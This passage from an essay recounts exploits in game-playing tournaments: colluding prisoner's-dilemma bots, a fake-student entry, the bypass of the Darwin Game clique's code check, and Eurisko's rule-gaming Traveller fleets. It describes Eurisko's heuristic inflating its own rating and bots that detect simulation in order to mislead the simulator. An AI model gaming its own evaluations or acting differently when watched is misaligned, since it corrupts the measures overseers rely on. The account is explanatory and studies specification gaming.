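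In 2005 the organisers repeated the contest with a limit of 20 bots per institution. Many others also entered teams, but Southampton again won the noisy league. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) lists the top scores. A scorer called BWIN, evidently Southampton's, averaged 433.8 points, and another team's scorer, IMM01, came second with 414.1. A version of Au and Nau's DBS, the bot that later won most of the noisy tournaments run by Harper and colleagues, came third with 408.0. DBS had no helpers, and according to Au and Nau, it would have beaten both scorers if teams had been limited to fewer than ten bots.

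### The Graz teams and their invented student

Slany and Kienreich, based in Graz, Austria, had entered groups of their own. In their CosaNostra group, the Godfather was the scorer and the Hitmen were its helpers. They used a more cautious handshake, which the Godfather and a Hitman repeated throughout their match. Each time, the Godfather used its moves to signal how long the Hitman should wait before the next handshake. An outsider that matched the first handshake by luck would probably fail a later one, and the Hitman would then start defecting. With 20 Hitmen, the Godfather won the noise-free league in 2005.

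Slany and Kienreich's largest group consisted of an Emperor and 11,110 numbered clones, but the organisers let in only one clone. Each helper gives its scorer 1,000 points in a 200-turn match and only 200 to each rival, so they calculate that another 100 helpers in 2004 would have put their scorer 43% ahead of Southampton's winner. They complain that Kendall had hinted in an email that large groups would be welcome.

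They also entered a scorer and a helper under the name Constantin Ionescu, an invented Romanian student. They sent the entry from a free email account in Romania, with deliberate typing errors and sloppy formatting. The organisers apparently did not notice, and the hidden scorer came fifth in the noise-free league in 2005. They had more invented people ready in case the organisers restricted groups.

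### Whether an organiser can detect collusion

Slany and Kienreich also prove that no program can recognise collusion in every case. For the proof, they count two programs as colluding if, after the first *i* moves, one plays D for the next *j* moves while the other plays C. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running.

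For any program M, we can write one bot that runs M first and, if M finishes, plays *i* Cs followed by *j* Ds, and a second bot that always plays C. By the definition above, these two bots collude exactly when M finishes. A perfect collusion detector could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so collusion is undecidable.

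The undecidability proof has little bearing on an actual tournament. It depends on bots that may compute forever before making their first move, and an organiser can disqualify those. With a time limit and a fixed number of turns, anyone can settle the question for two bots that make no random choices by running the match and reading the moves. The proof also rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, so an organiser could still catch most teams, or reject any bot whose code is too obscure to follow.

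The definition is also a poor match for what people mean by collusion. It counts a bot that always defects and one that always cooperates as colluding, even if their programmers have never heard of each other. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge this and say that formal methods alone cannot determine what is really collusion.

Slany and Kienreich's own false alarm is better evidence that collusion is hard to detect. In a 2005 league that allowed one bot per entrant, their OmegaTitForTat finished narrowly behind a bot called APavlov. They then found two low-ranked bots that kept cooperating while APavlov defected against them, but did not give in to plain Tit for Tat. This looked like a handshake with hidden helpers, except that the two bots also gave in to OmegaTitForTat, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had arranged nothing. Both successful bots had routines for recovering from mistakes, and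 the resulting moves happened to trigger a weakness in the other two, so the apparent collusion was most likely an opponent exploit that nobody had planned.

Large teams like Southampton's should be much easier to find in the match records, because dozens of helper bots defect against nearly everyone but keep cooperating with one scorer that exploits them. A team can hide this pattern by adding random moves or letting the scorer exploit its helpers only part of the time. Each helper then transfers fewer points, so the team needs more of them.

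### Cheating, a finding about groups or a fault in the scoring

Southampton did not break any rules. Kendall told Grossman that the rules did not exclude the strategy and that he thought it would be impossible to stop entrants from colluding. The university also disclosed what the team had done. Its announcement, Lewis's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (2004), begins by describing agents that collude rather than compete. The charge of cheating fits the Ionescu entry better, because its false name was meant to deceive the organisers about who had entered.

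Critics mostly argued that the win showed nothing about how cooperation evolves. Agoraphilia's *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) calls multiple entry a loophole and predicts that natural selection would remove the helpers, leaving the scorers with nobody to exploit. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a blog post by Cosma Shalizi, adds that a helper would do better by using the handshake to identify scorers and then defecting against them.

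The simplified tournament supports the critics. If its 223 bots are the starting pool of an evolutionary tournament, the helpers' share of the pool falls from 26% to 18% in one round and to less than 1% after five. The scorer's share grows from 0.4% to about 1.4% and then levels off, because by then the scorer does no better than the outsiders.

Rogers and colleagues reply that helpers are not losers when there is noise. In their simulations with teams of four or five, the helpers ranked directly below the scorer because they gained more from cooperating reliably with one another than they lost to the scorer. The researchers also ran repeated tournaments, eliminating one bot each time. Teams of three or more always won when they removed the bot with the lowest total so far, but teams won only about half the time when they removed the lowest scorer of the latest round instead. These results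 depend on weak opposition. In the real 2005 league, BWIN and its helpers averaged 379.9 points, fewer than any of the nine versions of DBS.

Sacrifice can also survive if bots meet only their neighbours. Jennings told Grossman that on a grid, where each bot copies a neighbour that does better, the whole population would end up colluding. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later got such a result with a modified design. Every member of their group starts as a scorer and has a 70% chance in each generation of becoming a helper, so new helpers replace those that die out. Starting from 20% of a 200-by-200 grid, the group drove out Tit for Tat, Grim and four other strategies in separate trials. Li, Li and colleagues agree that Southampton's original scheme fails in an ordinary evolutionary tournament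 because its helpers soon disappear.

A handshake can spread without any sacrifice, but other bots can imitate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes models in which bots that cooperate only with those that know a secret signal take over a population of defectors. Impostors that give the signal and then defect can then replace them. If a second signal is available, cooperation can start again, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection.

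The objection to the scoring seems the most convincing. In the comments on another blog post, Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin pointed out that the team had won only because the tournament rewarded the top places, since its average score was apparently low. Patri Friedman added that extra entries cost nothing, whereas a real army has to pay for the soldiers it sacrifices. In the simplified tournament, ranking teams by their average would put Southampton last, with 1.55 points a turn against the outsiders' 2.47. Recognition would still have some value under such a ranking, because in the simulations with noise, teams of three or more beat every outsider even on average. Sacrificing bots helps a team only when the organiser ranks bots individually and lets one entrant submit many.

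Limiting entries is an obvious remedy, but it is hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich note that Slany taught 750 computer science students a year, any of whom could have entered a helper bot under their own name. Entrants can also agree to cooperate without being recruited, as some did in LessWrong's Darwin Game by building their bots around identical code.

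## The LessWrong Darwin Games: cliques, imitators and attacks on the game's code

Two tournaments called the Darwin Game tested whether an alliance of bots can hold together when each author wants to win alone. Zvi Mowshowitz played in the first one in a college class in 2001 and described it on LessWrong in 2017. The LessWrong user lsusr ran the second in 2020 and let bots read each other's code, which the allies hoped would make betrayal impossible. Both times, bots that only pretended to belong to the alliance did better than the loyal members.

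### Splitting five points

The game is a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. On each turn, both bots bid a whole number from 0 to 5. If the bids add up to 5 or less, each bot scores its own bid. Otherwise, neither scores anything. Serious entrants nearly always bid 2 or 3. The table shows what the bot on the left earns.

| | Opponent bids 2 | Opponent bids 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bids 2 | 2 | 2 |
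| Bids 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two bids of 2 waste one point, and two bids of 3 waste all five. If one bot bids 3 and the other bids 2, nothing is wasted, and if they swap bids every turn, each averages 2.5 points. The best reply to a 3 is a 2, so the aggressive move isn't always better, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. A bot that always bids 3 can therefore push an opponent into accepting 2 points a turn.

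Two copies of the same program have trouble starting the alternation, since neither copy knows which of them should open with the 3. They can bid at random until their bids differ. If each bids 2 with probability *p*, the pair can expect to waste this many points first:

(*p*² + 5(1 − *p*)²) ÷ 2*p*(1 − *p*)

A reader of Mowshowitz's story worked out that the best value of *p* is about 0.69, which wastes 2.24 points, compared with 3 for tossing a coin.

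Differences of a few points matter because both games were evolutionary tournaments, in which a bot's share of the points in one round became its share of the pool in the next. Zack M. Davis, an entrant in 2020, thought his bot could survive on 200 points a match until another player pointed out how the scoring compounds. Suppose ten bots have equal shares, and one scores 200 while the other nine score 250. The lower-scoring bot's share falls from 10% to 200 ÷ (200 + 9 × 250), or 8.2%, after one round, and to about 1% after ten.

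### The first clique

In Mowshowitz's class, students described their bots and the professor wrote the code. There were about 30 entries, and the game ran for 200 rounds with 102 turns to a match. A student whom Mowshowitz calls David used the class mailing list to organise a clique. Its members agreed to open every match with 2, 0, 2, to cooperate with any bot that did the same, and to bid 3 for the rest of the match against any that didn't. The opening worked as a handshake, like Southampton's, but no member had agreed to lose to the others.

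Always bidding 3 against outsiders loses points in the early rounds, because an opponent that resists also bids 3 and both bots get nothing. An opponent that folds takes 2 points a turn and gives the clique member 3. Folders outscore resisters, so the resisters gradually disappear. Once only clique members and folders remain, a clique member earns 2.5 points a turn against its own kind and 3 against folders, while a folder earns 2 against clique members and 2.5 against other folders. Clique members are then half a point a turn ahead, whatever the mix.

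To get that far, though, the clique has to survive the resisters, and a small change in the starting pool can decide whether it does. Another reader simulated a pool of 28% clique members, 31% folders and 41% resisters, and the clique took over. It died out when one percentage point was shifted from folders to resisters.

After one round of the actual game, most clique members had slipped from 100 copies to about 98. Mowshowitz's bot, which offered everyone an even split, had about 109, and David and two other members had about 130 each. (The numbers are from Mowshowitz's memory.) Those three bots sent the 2, 0, 2 signal and got the benefits of membership, but they also cooperated with outsiders. Without them the clique was too small, and the loyal members died out. Mowshowitz thinks about two more loyal members would have been enough for the clique to wipe out everyone else.

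Eventually only the three imitators and Mowshowitz's bot were left in the pool, and his bot's share was slowly shrinking when the game ended. Classmates were furious with David. Mowshowitz found the betrayal predictable, since anyone who cared about winning could see that it was better to send the signal and then cooperate with outsiders.

### A clique that checks its members' code

lsusr kept the bids and the scoring but changed what a bot could know. Under the rules of *The Darwin Game*, a bot knew which round it was in and could read its opponent's source code. Two copies of the same program automatically got 2.5 points each per turn, so they no longer had to solve the coordination problem. Players could form alliances with one another, but nobody could enter several bots that helped each other. lsusr wrote bots for people who couldn't program and added "silly" ones, such as a bot that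 always bid 0. In all, 54 bots took part.

David's clique had no way to enforce its agreement, and a player called Vanilla_cabs saw that access to opponents' source code could provide one. Vanilla_cabs proposed a shared program, CloneBot, that would compare its opponent's code with its own. If the code matched, the two bots would start alternating 2 and 3 without using any turns for a handshake. A rule based on their source text and the round number would decide which bot bid 3 first, and this was meant to even out over time.

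Bots with identical code would tie, but the members wanted a chance to win. Each could therefore add a private section, the payload, whose contents the check ignored. The payload would take control in round 90, when the members expected their clones to have eliminated everyone else. Vanilla_cabs set a minimum of six members and eventually announced ten.

A player called Measure objected publicly that even if the plan worked, the members would then face the same contest among themselves, so they might as well let the best bot win from the start. Measure also asked prospective members how surprised they would be if someone got past the code check. Vanilla_cabs replied that the rules allowed coordination and that other players might be forming cliques in secret.

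Members of the clique didn't trust each other much. Vanilla_cabs had left a hole in an early version of the check to see who would report it. About three members saw the code, and only Lanrian reported the hole. Another, Taleuntum, had joined mainly to look for such mistakes and planned to use the hole until Vanilla_cabs closed it. Vanilla_cabs still didn't fully trust Lanrian, who had asked for changes that made the clones easier to simulate, though Lanrian's motives turned out to be honest. Two other members agreed separately that after round 90 their bots would recognise each other by lines from *The Matrix* hidden in their code, and that in round 150 one would bid 0 while the other bid 5.

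### How Multicore got past the check

Multicore saw the clique as a serious threat and joined it late, planning to betray it. The clique's check split both programs into lines and compared everything before the payload. It also required every later line to be deeply indented, so that nobody could use the payload to redefine the shared code.

After more than eight hours of work, which included reading Python's own source code, Multicore found a rarely used character that the check treated as the end of a line but Python did not. Multicore replaced the line breaks after a comment in the shared code with this character. The check still found the right lines in the right order, but Python treated them as one long comment, skipped them, and ran Multicore's own code.

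This was an opponent exploit, because it used a weakness in the other clones rather than in the referee software. Comparing the two complete programs would have stopped it, since programs with the same text follow the same strategy. Vanilla_cabs couldn't use that check because the members wanted to compete with one another later, so their programs carried different payloads. The clique therefore adopted a more complicated check, and Multicore got in because of that added complexity.

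Multicore's entry, EarlyBirdMimicBot, cooperated with the clones and was programmed to continue until round 90. It sought an even split with most other bots and gave in to persistent attackers only in early rounds. If an opponent's program was very simple, EarlyBirdMimicBot ran a copy of it against every possible sequence of 2s and 3s for the next few turns and chose the sequence that scored best.

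To give this search something to find, Multicore got two people who had no time for a proper entry to submit a PasswordBot each. A PasswordBot bid 3 twice, then bid 2 for the rest of the match if its opponent had bid 2 both times. These helpers were much like Southampton's, but they were legal because different people had entered them. According to *The Darwin Game*, Multicore looked through the code after the tournament and found that the PasswordBots were the only opponents simple enough for EarlyBirdMimicBot to simulate, so the search had added very little.

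### The order in which the bots died

In the official run, bots died in this order:

| Round | Bots that died |
|---|---|
| 2–18 | 18 of the 21 silly bots and several weak entries |
| 26 | AbstractSpyTreeBot, Davis's simulator |
| 43–49 | All eight clones |
| 50–109 | Most of the remaining simple cooperators |
| 172 | LiamGoddard |
| 436 | MeasureBot and SimplePatternFinderBot |
| 579 | BendBot, entered by Mowshowitz |
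| 1,208 | CooperateBot, entered by Insub |

Eight of the ten announced members had submitted real clones, one had submitted nothing, and the tenth was Multicore. MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it during the next 20 and was the only bot left at the end. The clones' truce never expired because no clone reached round 90, and neither the payloads nor the secret pact ever took effect.

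Vanilla_cabs had programmed the clones to become steadily greedier towards outsiders between rounds 10 and 60. A simplified pool shows how this helped the mimic. Suppose it contains 30% clones, 60% outsiders that resist and 10% mimics, and that clones and outsiders bid 3 against each other until the match ends. The average points per turn are then:

- Clone: 2.5 × (30% + 10%) = 1.00
- Outsider: 2.5 × (60% + 10%) = 1.75
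- Mimic: 2.5 × 100% = 2.50

The mimic's share grows from 10% to about 16% in one round, while the clones' share falls from 30% to about 19%. The mimic gains because the clones and the outsiders keep each other's scores low. It takes nothing from the clones, which earn as much as it does from their matches with it. A commenter on *The Darwin Game* gave this explanation for an earlier, unofficial run, and it is more accurate than lsusr's remark in the same instalment that the mimic had taken the lead "off the backs of the Clone Army".

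The clones were also too few to benefit from their aggression. At the start, other bots outnumbered them by about six to one. The clique could still have grown if enough opponents had given in, but Multicore pointed out that few did, and usually only after ten turns or more.

After the clones were gone, the survivors mostly cooperated, and a bot's share of the pool became decisive. Suppose two copies of the same bot score 250 points each when they meet, while two different bots need a few turns to coordinate and score 247 each. A bot with 60% of the pool then averages 248.8 points, and its rival with 40% averages 248.2. The larger bot therefore grows, but extremely slowly, which helps explain why the last rival survived until round 1,208. Mowshowitz, who came third with a bot he had only described in words, concluded that entering the endgame with the largest share mattered more than playing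 it slightly better.

### Attacks on bots that simulate

Within a day of the announcement, Davis had written and published AbstractSpyTreeBot, which predicted its opponents' moves by running their code. Running an opponent's code is risky because it may never finish, may detect that it is being simulated and behave differently, or may tamper with the program running it.

MeasureBot was built to tamper with opponents that ran its code. When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran that code to predict MeasureBot's bids, the code located AbstractSpyTreeBot in the computer's memory and replaced its bidding function with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot then bid 5 every turn and won the match 500–0. Such matches added only a little to MeasureBot's early lead, because AbstractSpyTreeBot made up only about 2% of its opponents. MeasureBot was also very good at taking points from silly bots. The attack did not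 affect EarlyBirdMimicBot, whose cautious design kept it from running MeasureBot's code.

This exploit is hard to classify. It resembles an opponent exploit because MeasureBot didn't touch the scores or the referee program, and Davis could have protected his bot by isolating its simulations. But MeasureBot won by rewriting a rival's program during a match, which lsusr could have prevented by running each bot in a separate process. lsusr described the method with evident admiration and let the result stand.

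Players could also exploit the penalty for slow programs. lsusr had warned that a bot that computed endlessly could be disqualified and the tournament restarted without it. A player could therefore write a bot that made any opponent simulating it hang, so that the opponent would be disqualified. Fear of such traps probably changed the field more than the traps themselves did. Taleuntum wrote one but never submitted it. He told the other clique members that he had submitted it, and one of them said afterwards that they might have entered a simulator if they hadn't believed him. Another member hid a trap in a payload, which never ran. The tight time limit had already ruled out Taleuntum's own plan for a simulator, and lsusr refused to write simulators for people who couldn't program.

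Players also looked for weaknesses in the tournament software. One suggested that a bot could crash on purpose to signal its allies, which would notice in the restarted game that it was missing. lsusr answered that the software created a fresh copy of each bot for every match, so no bot could tell who else was in the pool. After the tournament, a commenter noticed that the rules stopped bots from altering an opponent's source file but not their own. If the software reloaded the files between rounds, a bot could have exploited the silly bots for 10 or 20 rounds and then overwritten itself with a genuine clone.

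### The mutant run

The official run was lsusr's third attempt. In the first, the tournament software had two errors. It gave each bot its own previous bid labelled as the opponent's, and it gave the round number as 0 in every round. lsusr restarted the tournament but also played the faulty version to the end, as *The Mutant Game* (2020).

The errors hurt the clones much less than the outsiders. Tit for Tat bots copied themselves and so kept repeating their opening bid. The clones could still recognise each other, because the software delivered their source code correctly. They also stayed on their friendliest setting, because they became greedier only as the round number rose. Going by the populations in *The Mutant Game*, by round 30 the eight clones held 81% of the pool and the mimic 19%, with only a few other bots left. The last outsider died in round 46.

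The truce couldn't end either, because the round number the clones used was stuck at 0 and never reached 90. A side effect of the errors now decided how they competed. In each pair, one bot kept bidding 3 and the other 2, so they split the points 300–200. The rule for choosing who bid 3 depended partly on the round number, so the same bot won the split every time. lsusr compared the result to rock-paper-scissors, since each clone beat some of the others and lost to the rest. EarlyBirdMimicBot was eliminated in round 243, and Taleuntum's clone, CliqueZviBot, won two rounds later.

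During the first rounds, players had noticed that some clones were doing much better than others, although all were supposed to play alike. Vanilla_cabs suspected luck, reasoning that a clone that happened to meet the bot that always bid 0 in the first round would gain a lasting lead. Another player pointed out that CliqueZviBot seemed to beat the average clone in every round. A fixed 300–200 split would produce that pattern, but a lucky start wouldn't.

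### How much was luck

The second attempt had neither error, but lsusr had left out AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake. Five bots show how much the results varied:

| | Mutant run | Run with a bot missing | Official run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBirdMimicBot | Died in round 243 | Survived | Won |
| CliqueZviBot | Won | Died in round 53 | Died in round 49 |
| MeasureBot | Died in round 15 | Survived | Died in round 436 |
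| LiamGoddard | Died in round 16 | Survived | Died in round 172 |
| Insub's CooperateBot | Died in round 15 | Died in round 254 | Second |

The middle run stopped after 500 rounds with four survivors, including BendBot. lsusr called the run's last 400 rounds a random walk, in which bots with small populations died out through bad luck.

The clones' failure is the most solid result. All eight died between rounds 42 and 60 in one run and between rounds 43 and 49 in the other, as one would expect if their growing aggression was to blame. The mimic's success in both runs is encouraging for Multicore, but a bot with only an even chance of doing that well would manage it twice in a row a quarter of the time. The order of the bots behind the mimic is even weaker evidence. Insub's bot rose from fifth to second, but one run of each kind isn't enough to show whether it benefited from AbstractSpyTreeBot's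 return or from chance. The mutant run can't be used to measure luck because its rules were different.

The obvious remedy would be to repeat the official run. Mowshowitz asked whether the result would always look the same, and what would happen with no silly bots or with 101 turns per match instead of 100. The extra turn could have mattered to his own bot, which started with a 2 in some rounds. Alternation makes up for that lower opening bid when the number of turns is even.

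### A tournament with only one turn

An earlier LessWrong tournament shows how much repetition can change a ranking. In 2013 Alex Mennen invited people to write bots for a prisoner's dilemma lasting a single turn. Each bot had ten seconds to cooperate or defect, and with no earlier moves to react to, it could base its choice only on its opponent's source code. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored the code and chose at random.

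Random bots are awkward opponents for a simulator. If a bot tosses a coin, running it once in advance reveals nothing about the next toss. But the winners had also been lucky. A reader repeated the whole tournament 100 times and published the averages:

| Entry | How it played | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Waited nine seconds and defected, except against bots that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
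| selbram | Defected in every original match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Random, even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three bots that always cooperate | Identical | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |

The three identical cooperators finished up to four points apart in the original tournament, more than the gap between first and third place. Across 100 runs, the difference between them almost disappeared, and the two bots that had chosen with even odds fell to sixth and seventh.

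Quinn's bot, which had the best average, stalled to make bots that simulated it run out of time. Under Mennen's rules, a bot that timed out was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if that bot had defected. An opponent that simulated Quinn's bot twice would need 18 seconds and time out. It would then get 0 points instead of the 1 it would have got for mutual defection, while Quinn got 1 either way. Quinn explained that the purpose of the delay was to lower the other player's score.

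Hurting an opponent without gaining points makes sense only because a tournament ranks its entrants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* cites Mennen's contest as an example and discusses how organisers should reward results. Several entrants complained at the time that a prize for first place made a positive-sum game zero-sum.

Quinn's code also tested whether it was being simulated. Quinn had heard that some players might save time by deleting waiting commands from an opponent's code before running it, so the bot checked the clock after its nine-second wait. If no time had passed, the bot was in an edited simulation and could mislead whoever was running it. No entrant had edited opponents' code in this way, so the test never had any effect. Other simulators ran a timer alongside the opponent's code and defected if the code took too long.

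selbram's bot defected every time for a different reason. It was meant to cooperate with opponents that properly simulated it, and selbram had expected many more of those. A commenter thought that the more serious entrants had spent their effort on outwitting one another and neglected the simple bots that filled the field. That may be too harsh, because some had spared the simple cooperators on purpose. One of them, BloodyShrimp, hoped to look trustworthy to bots that tested how an opponent treats a cooperator.

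### Getting simulators to cooperate

Researchers call the study of such contests program equilibrium. If program A runs program B to see what it will do, and B runs A for the same reason, neither finishes. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, discusses his solution to this problem. His bot cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such bots meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average, when one of the simulated bots cooperates without simulating the other. Each bot earlier in the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Unlike CloneBot, this design doesn't require the two programs to share any text.

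A bot that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's bot only 10% of the time, but the design does badly against other simple programs. It cooperates with a bot that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more, and the interview covers ways to avoid this. It would also have cooperated about half the time with the evenly random bots in Mennen's field and gained nothing by doing so, because their choices didn't depend on its own.

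Conditions were better for simulation in a 2014 LessWrong tournament, where eleven bots played matches of 100 turns and could simulate each other before every move. The organiser ran the elimination contest 1,000 times, and 963 of those runs ended in a tie between the same three bots. All three simulated opponents to find out whether they would punish a defection, and generally cooperated with those that would. In another 32 runs, a bot called TatForTit won by defecting on the second-to-last turn against the only other finalist. Simulation may still have added little, since the programmer who wrote DavidMonRoBot, which tied for first place overall, thought after seeing the results that plain Tit for Tat would have done about as well.

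## Eurisko, a crashed board game and hide-and-seek: winning through gaps in the rules

The players who attacked the Darwin Game's code knew which weakness they were targeting. But a search program can exploit a gap in the rules that nobody has noticed, because it tries many designs and keeps the ones that win. An early example is Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets of imaginary spaceships for two war game tournaments in 1981 and 1982.

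In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of the game Traveller, each entrant had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Eurisko designed its fleet in advance but took no part in the battles, so it was not a bot. Lenat commanded the fleet against people who had designed theirs by hand. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes most battles as tactically trivial, with the better fleet winning, so the difficulty was in the design. A ship had about 50 parameters with about ten values each, which makes roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships.

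### How Eurisko designed a fleet

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including the weapons, the types of damage and the course of a battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with moderate armour and one enormous gun. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for getting the most out of a limited budget, to arrive at a similar fleet. Most entrants brought similar fleets too, so Eurisko began its search by learning to beat the kind of fleet it would later face.

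The search repeated these steps:

1. Eurisko changed a fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and threw out any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser and wrote several general rules, any of which would have picked the winner.
4. It checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.
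5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

The first changes were random, but the rules soon favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few random ancestors, much as trainers now draw self-play opponents from a pool of past versions. When fleets beat one another in a cycle, Eurisko kept all the rules involved, lowered their ratings and tried a very different design.

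Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, says Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time, with each battle taking between 2 and 30 minutes. Together, these figures imply an average of just under eight minutes per battle, which is within Lenat's range.

Eurisko also rated its own concepts by how useful they had been. The rating of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. In one run, Lenat noticed a new heuristic, or rule of thumb, whose rating kept rising. As Johnson tells it, the heuristic only looked for the concepts with the highest ratings and entered its own name as their creator. It won no battles, but it was an engine exploit because it altered the records that Eurisko used to rate its heuristics.

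### The fleet of 1981

Players on a Traveller mailing list reposted the ship list in 1995 (Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*). Of the 96 ships, 75 belonged to a single class of 11,100 tons. These were hollowed-out asteroids, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile batteries. An opponent's big gun could destroy one with a single shot, but 20 ships with one such gun each could sink at most 20 of the 96 in an exchange of fire. Lenat gives the numbers for a typical battle:

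| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

In every exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost more ships than it sank, but it still won easily. Its second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. Later opponents gave up within a round or two.

Buying many cheap, tough ships was arguably just good play. Other features of the fleet relied on oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon but absorbed damage.

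The clearest rule exploit decided the final, although Lenat never had to carry it out. In one of Eurisko's simulated battles, the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a lifeboat that the other side could not hit. Eurisko turned this accident into a design rule, so Lenat's fleet included tiny, very agile ships. It also included a strange, slow ship with one huge accelerator gun, in case an opponent had tiny, agile ships too. Lenat's opponent in the final had a similar armoured fleet. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave a single unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and start the battle again, as many times as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

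It is unclear whether the threat would have worked against everyone. When Spinward Flow and other players later discussed the fleet on a Traveller forum, one objected that a few missile bays or large accelerator guns would have destroyed the ship in front. But Lenat's opponent had few large weapons and no ship designed to hit fast ones, so he may have been right to give up.

### A new set of rules and a second win

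Lenat's files at Stanford contain Housman's draft of new tournament rules from early 1982, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982). Housman observes that the "Rocks" had won instead of the expected wedge-shaped battleships, and that some battles had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result. His 15 proposals included a ban on repairs, a limit on missiles (which weighed nothing and never ran out) and a rule that a lucky dice roll could hit any ship. He also wanted to stop designers from buying single batteries of weapons just to absorb hits. The final rules may have differed from the draft, but Lenat confirms that they banned repairs.

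Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. In the first year that would have been too late for Eurisko to find a winning fleet, but by 1982 it had general heuristics that still applied. One was to choose a solution that was almost, but not quite, the most extreme. In 1981 this had meant 96 ships out of a possible 100 and an agility slightly above the minimum. Under the new rules it led to a ship with almost no defences. Lenat credited this ship with winning the final, where the opponent again resigned without firing. Most of the other ships were now very fast and had no armour.

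The second fleet is much less well documented than the first. In Hobby Pages' blog post *Note to Self* (2025), a Traveller enthusiast reports being unable to find the ship list. Later retellings also confuse the two years. A commenter called jonoff noticed that Johnson describes heavily armoured ships, whereas Lenat, in a 2009 *New Yorker* article, remembered ships with no defence and no mobility. Lenat's recollection fits neither fleet in his 1983 paper, since the first was slow but armoured and the second was unarmoured but fast. The paper is more reliable because Lenat wrote it soon after the events.

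The organisers were chagrined by the first win, but they gave Lenat the honorary title of admiral and introduced the new rules. After the second win they asked him not to come back, and told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He stayed away. In a forum thread called *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, one player sympathised with the organisers, because people had come to have fun and found themselves test subjects. The player also recalled that the tournament's settings changed every year anyway, so some of the 1982 changes may have had nothing to do with Eurisko.

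### How much of the win was Eurisko's

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and that neither could have won alone. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. Human selection therefore played a large part in a result that people often cite as a win by a machine.

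Other documents confirm the fleet and its 1981 victory but give little detail about how it was designed. Mark Clark told the mailing list that the publisher's magazine credited the design to Lenat, called it the "most unique" fleet and did not mention a computer. According to Hobby Pages, the event Lenat won, at the Origins convention in California, was one of three national tournaments that year. Other people won the other two, reportedly with conventional fleets, and there was no play-off.

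Luck is an unlikely explanation. Both of Lenat's tournaments had six elimination rounds, and a fleet with an even chance in each battle would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* raises a better objection, suggesting that the win reveals more about the game than about Eurisko. If fleet design decides most battles, any program that simulates enough battles might find a winning fleet. In support of this view, the 1981 runner-up had arrived at a similar, though less extreme, fleet without Eurisko.

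Someone may eventually be able to test this. In 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer found Eurisko's code in a Stanford archive, along with files related to Traveller (White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*). Another programmer then got Eurisko running with almost no changes. According to *Eurisko lives*, a later forum post, the people working on it had promised to release the Traveller part but had not yet done so. Even a complete copy would lack the decisions Lenat made each morning, so a rerun that failed to find the fleet would not prove his account wrong.

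### The move that crashed its opponents

Lenat understood Eurisko's loopholes well enough to use one as a threat. But in a 1997 student tournament, a bot won through a gap its author apparently hadn't known about. Lehman and colleagues include the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs.

For their final project, students in a graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote bots that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. Most of the bots searched through possible moves, but one used a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The network's output passed through an exponential function before it became a board position, which let the bot choose from a very wide range of squares.

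The evolved network began its games with a move extremely far away. Many opponents stored the board as a grid and enlarged the grid to include every new move. They ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

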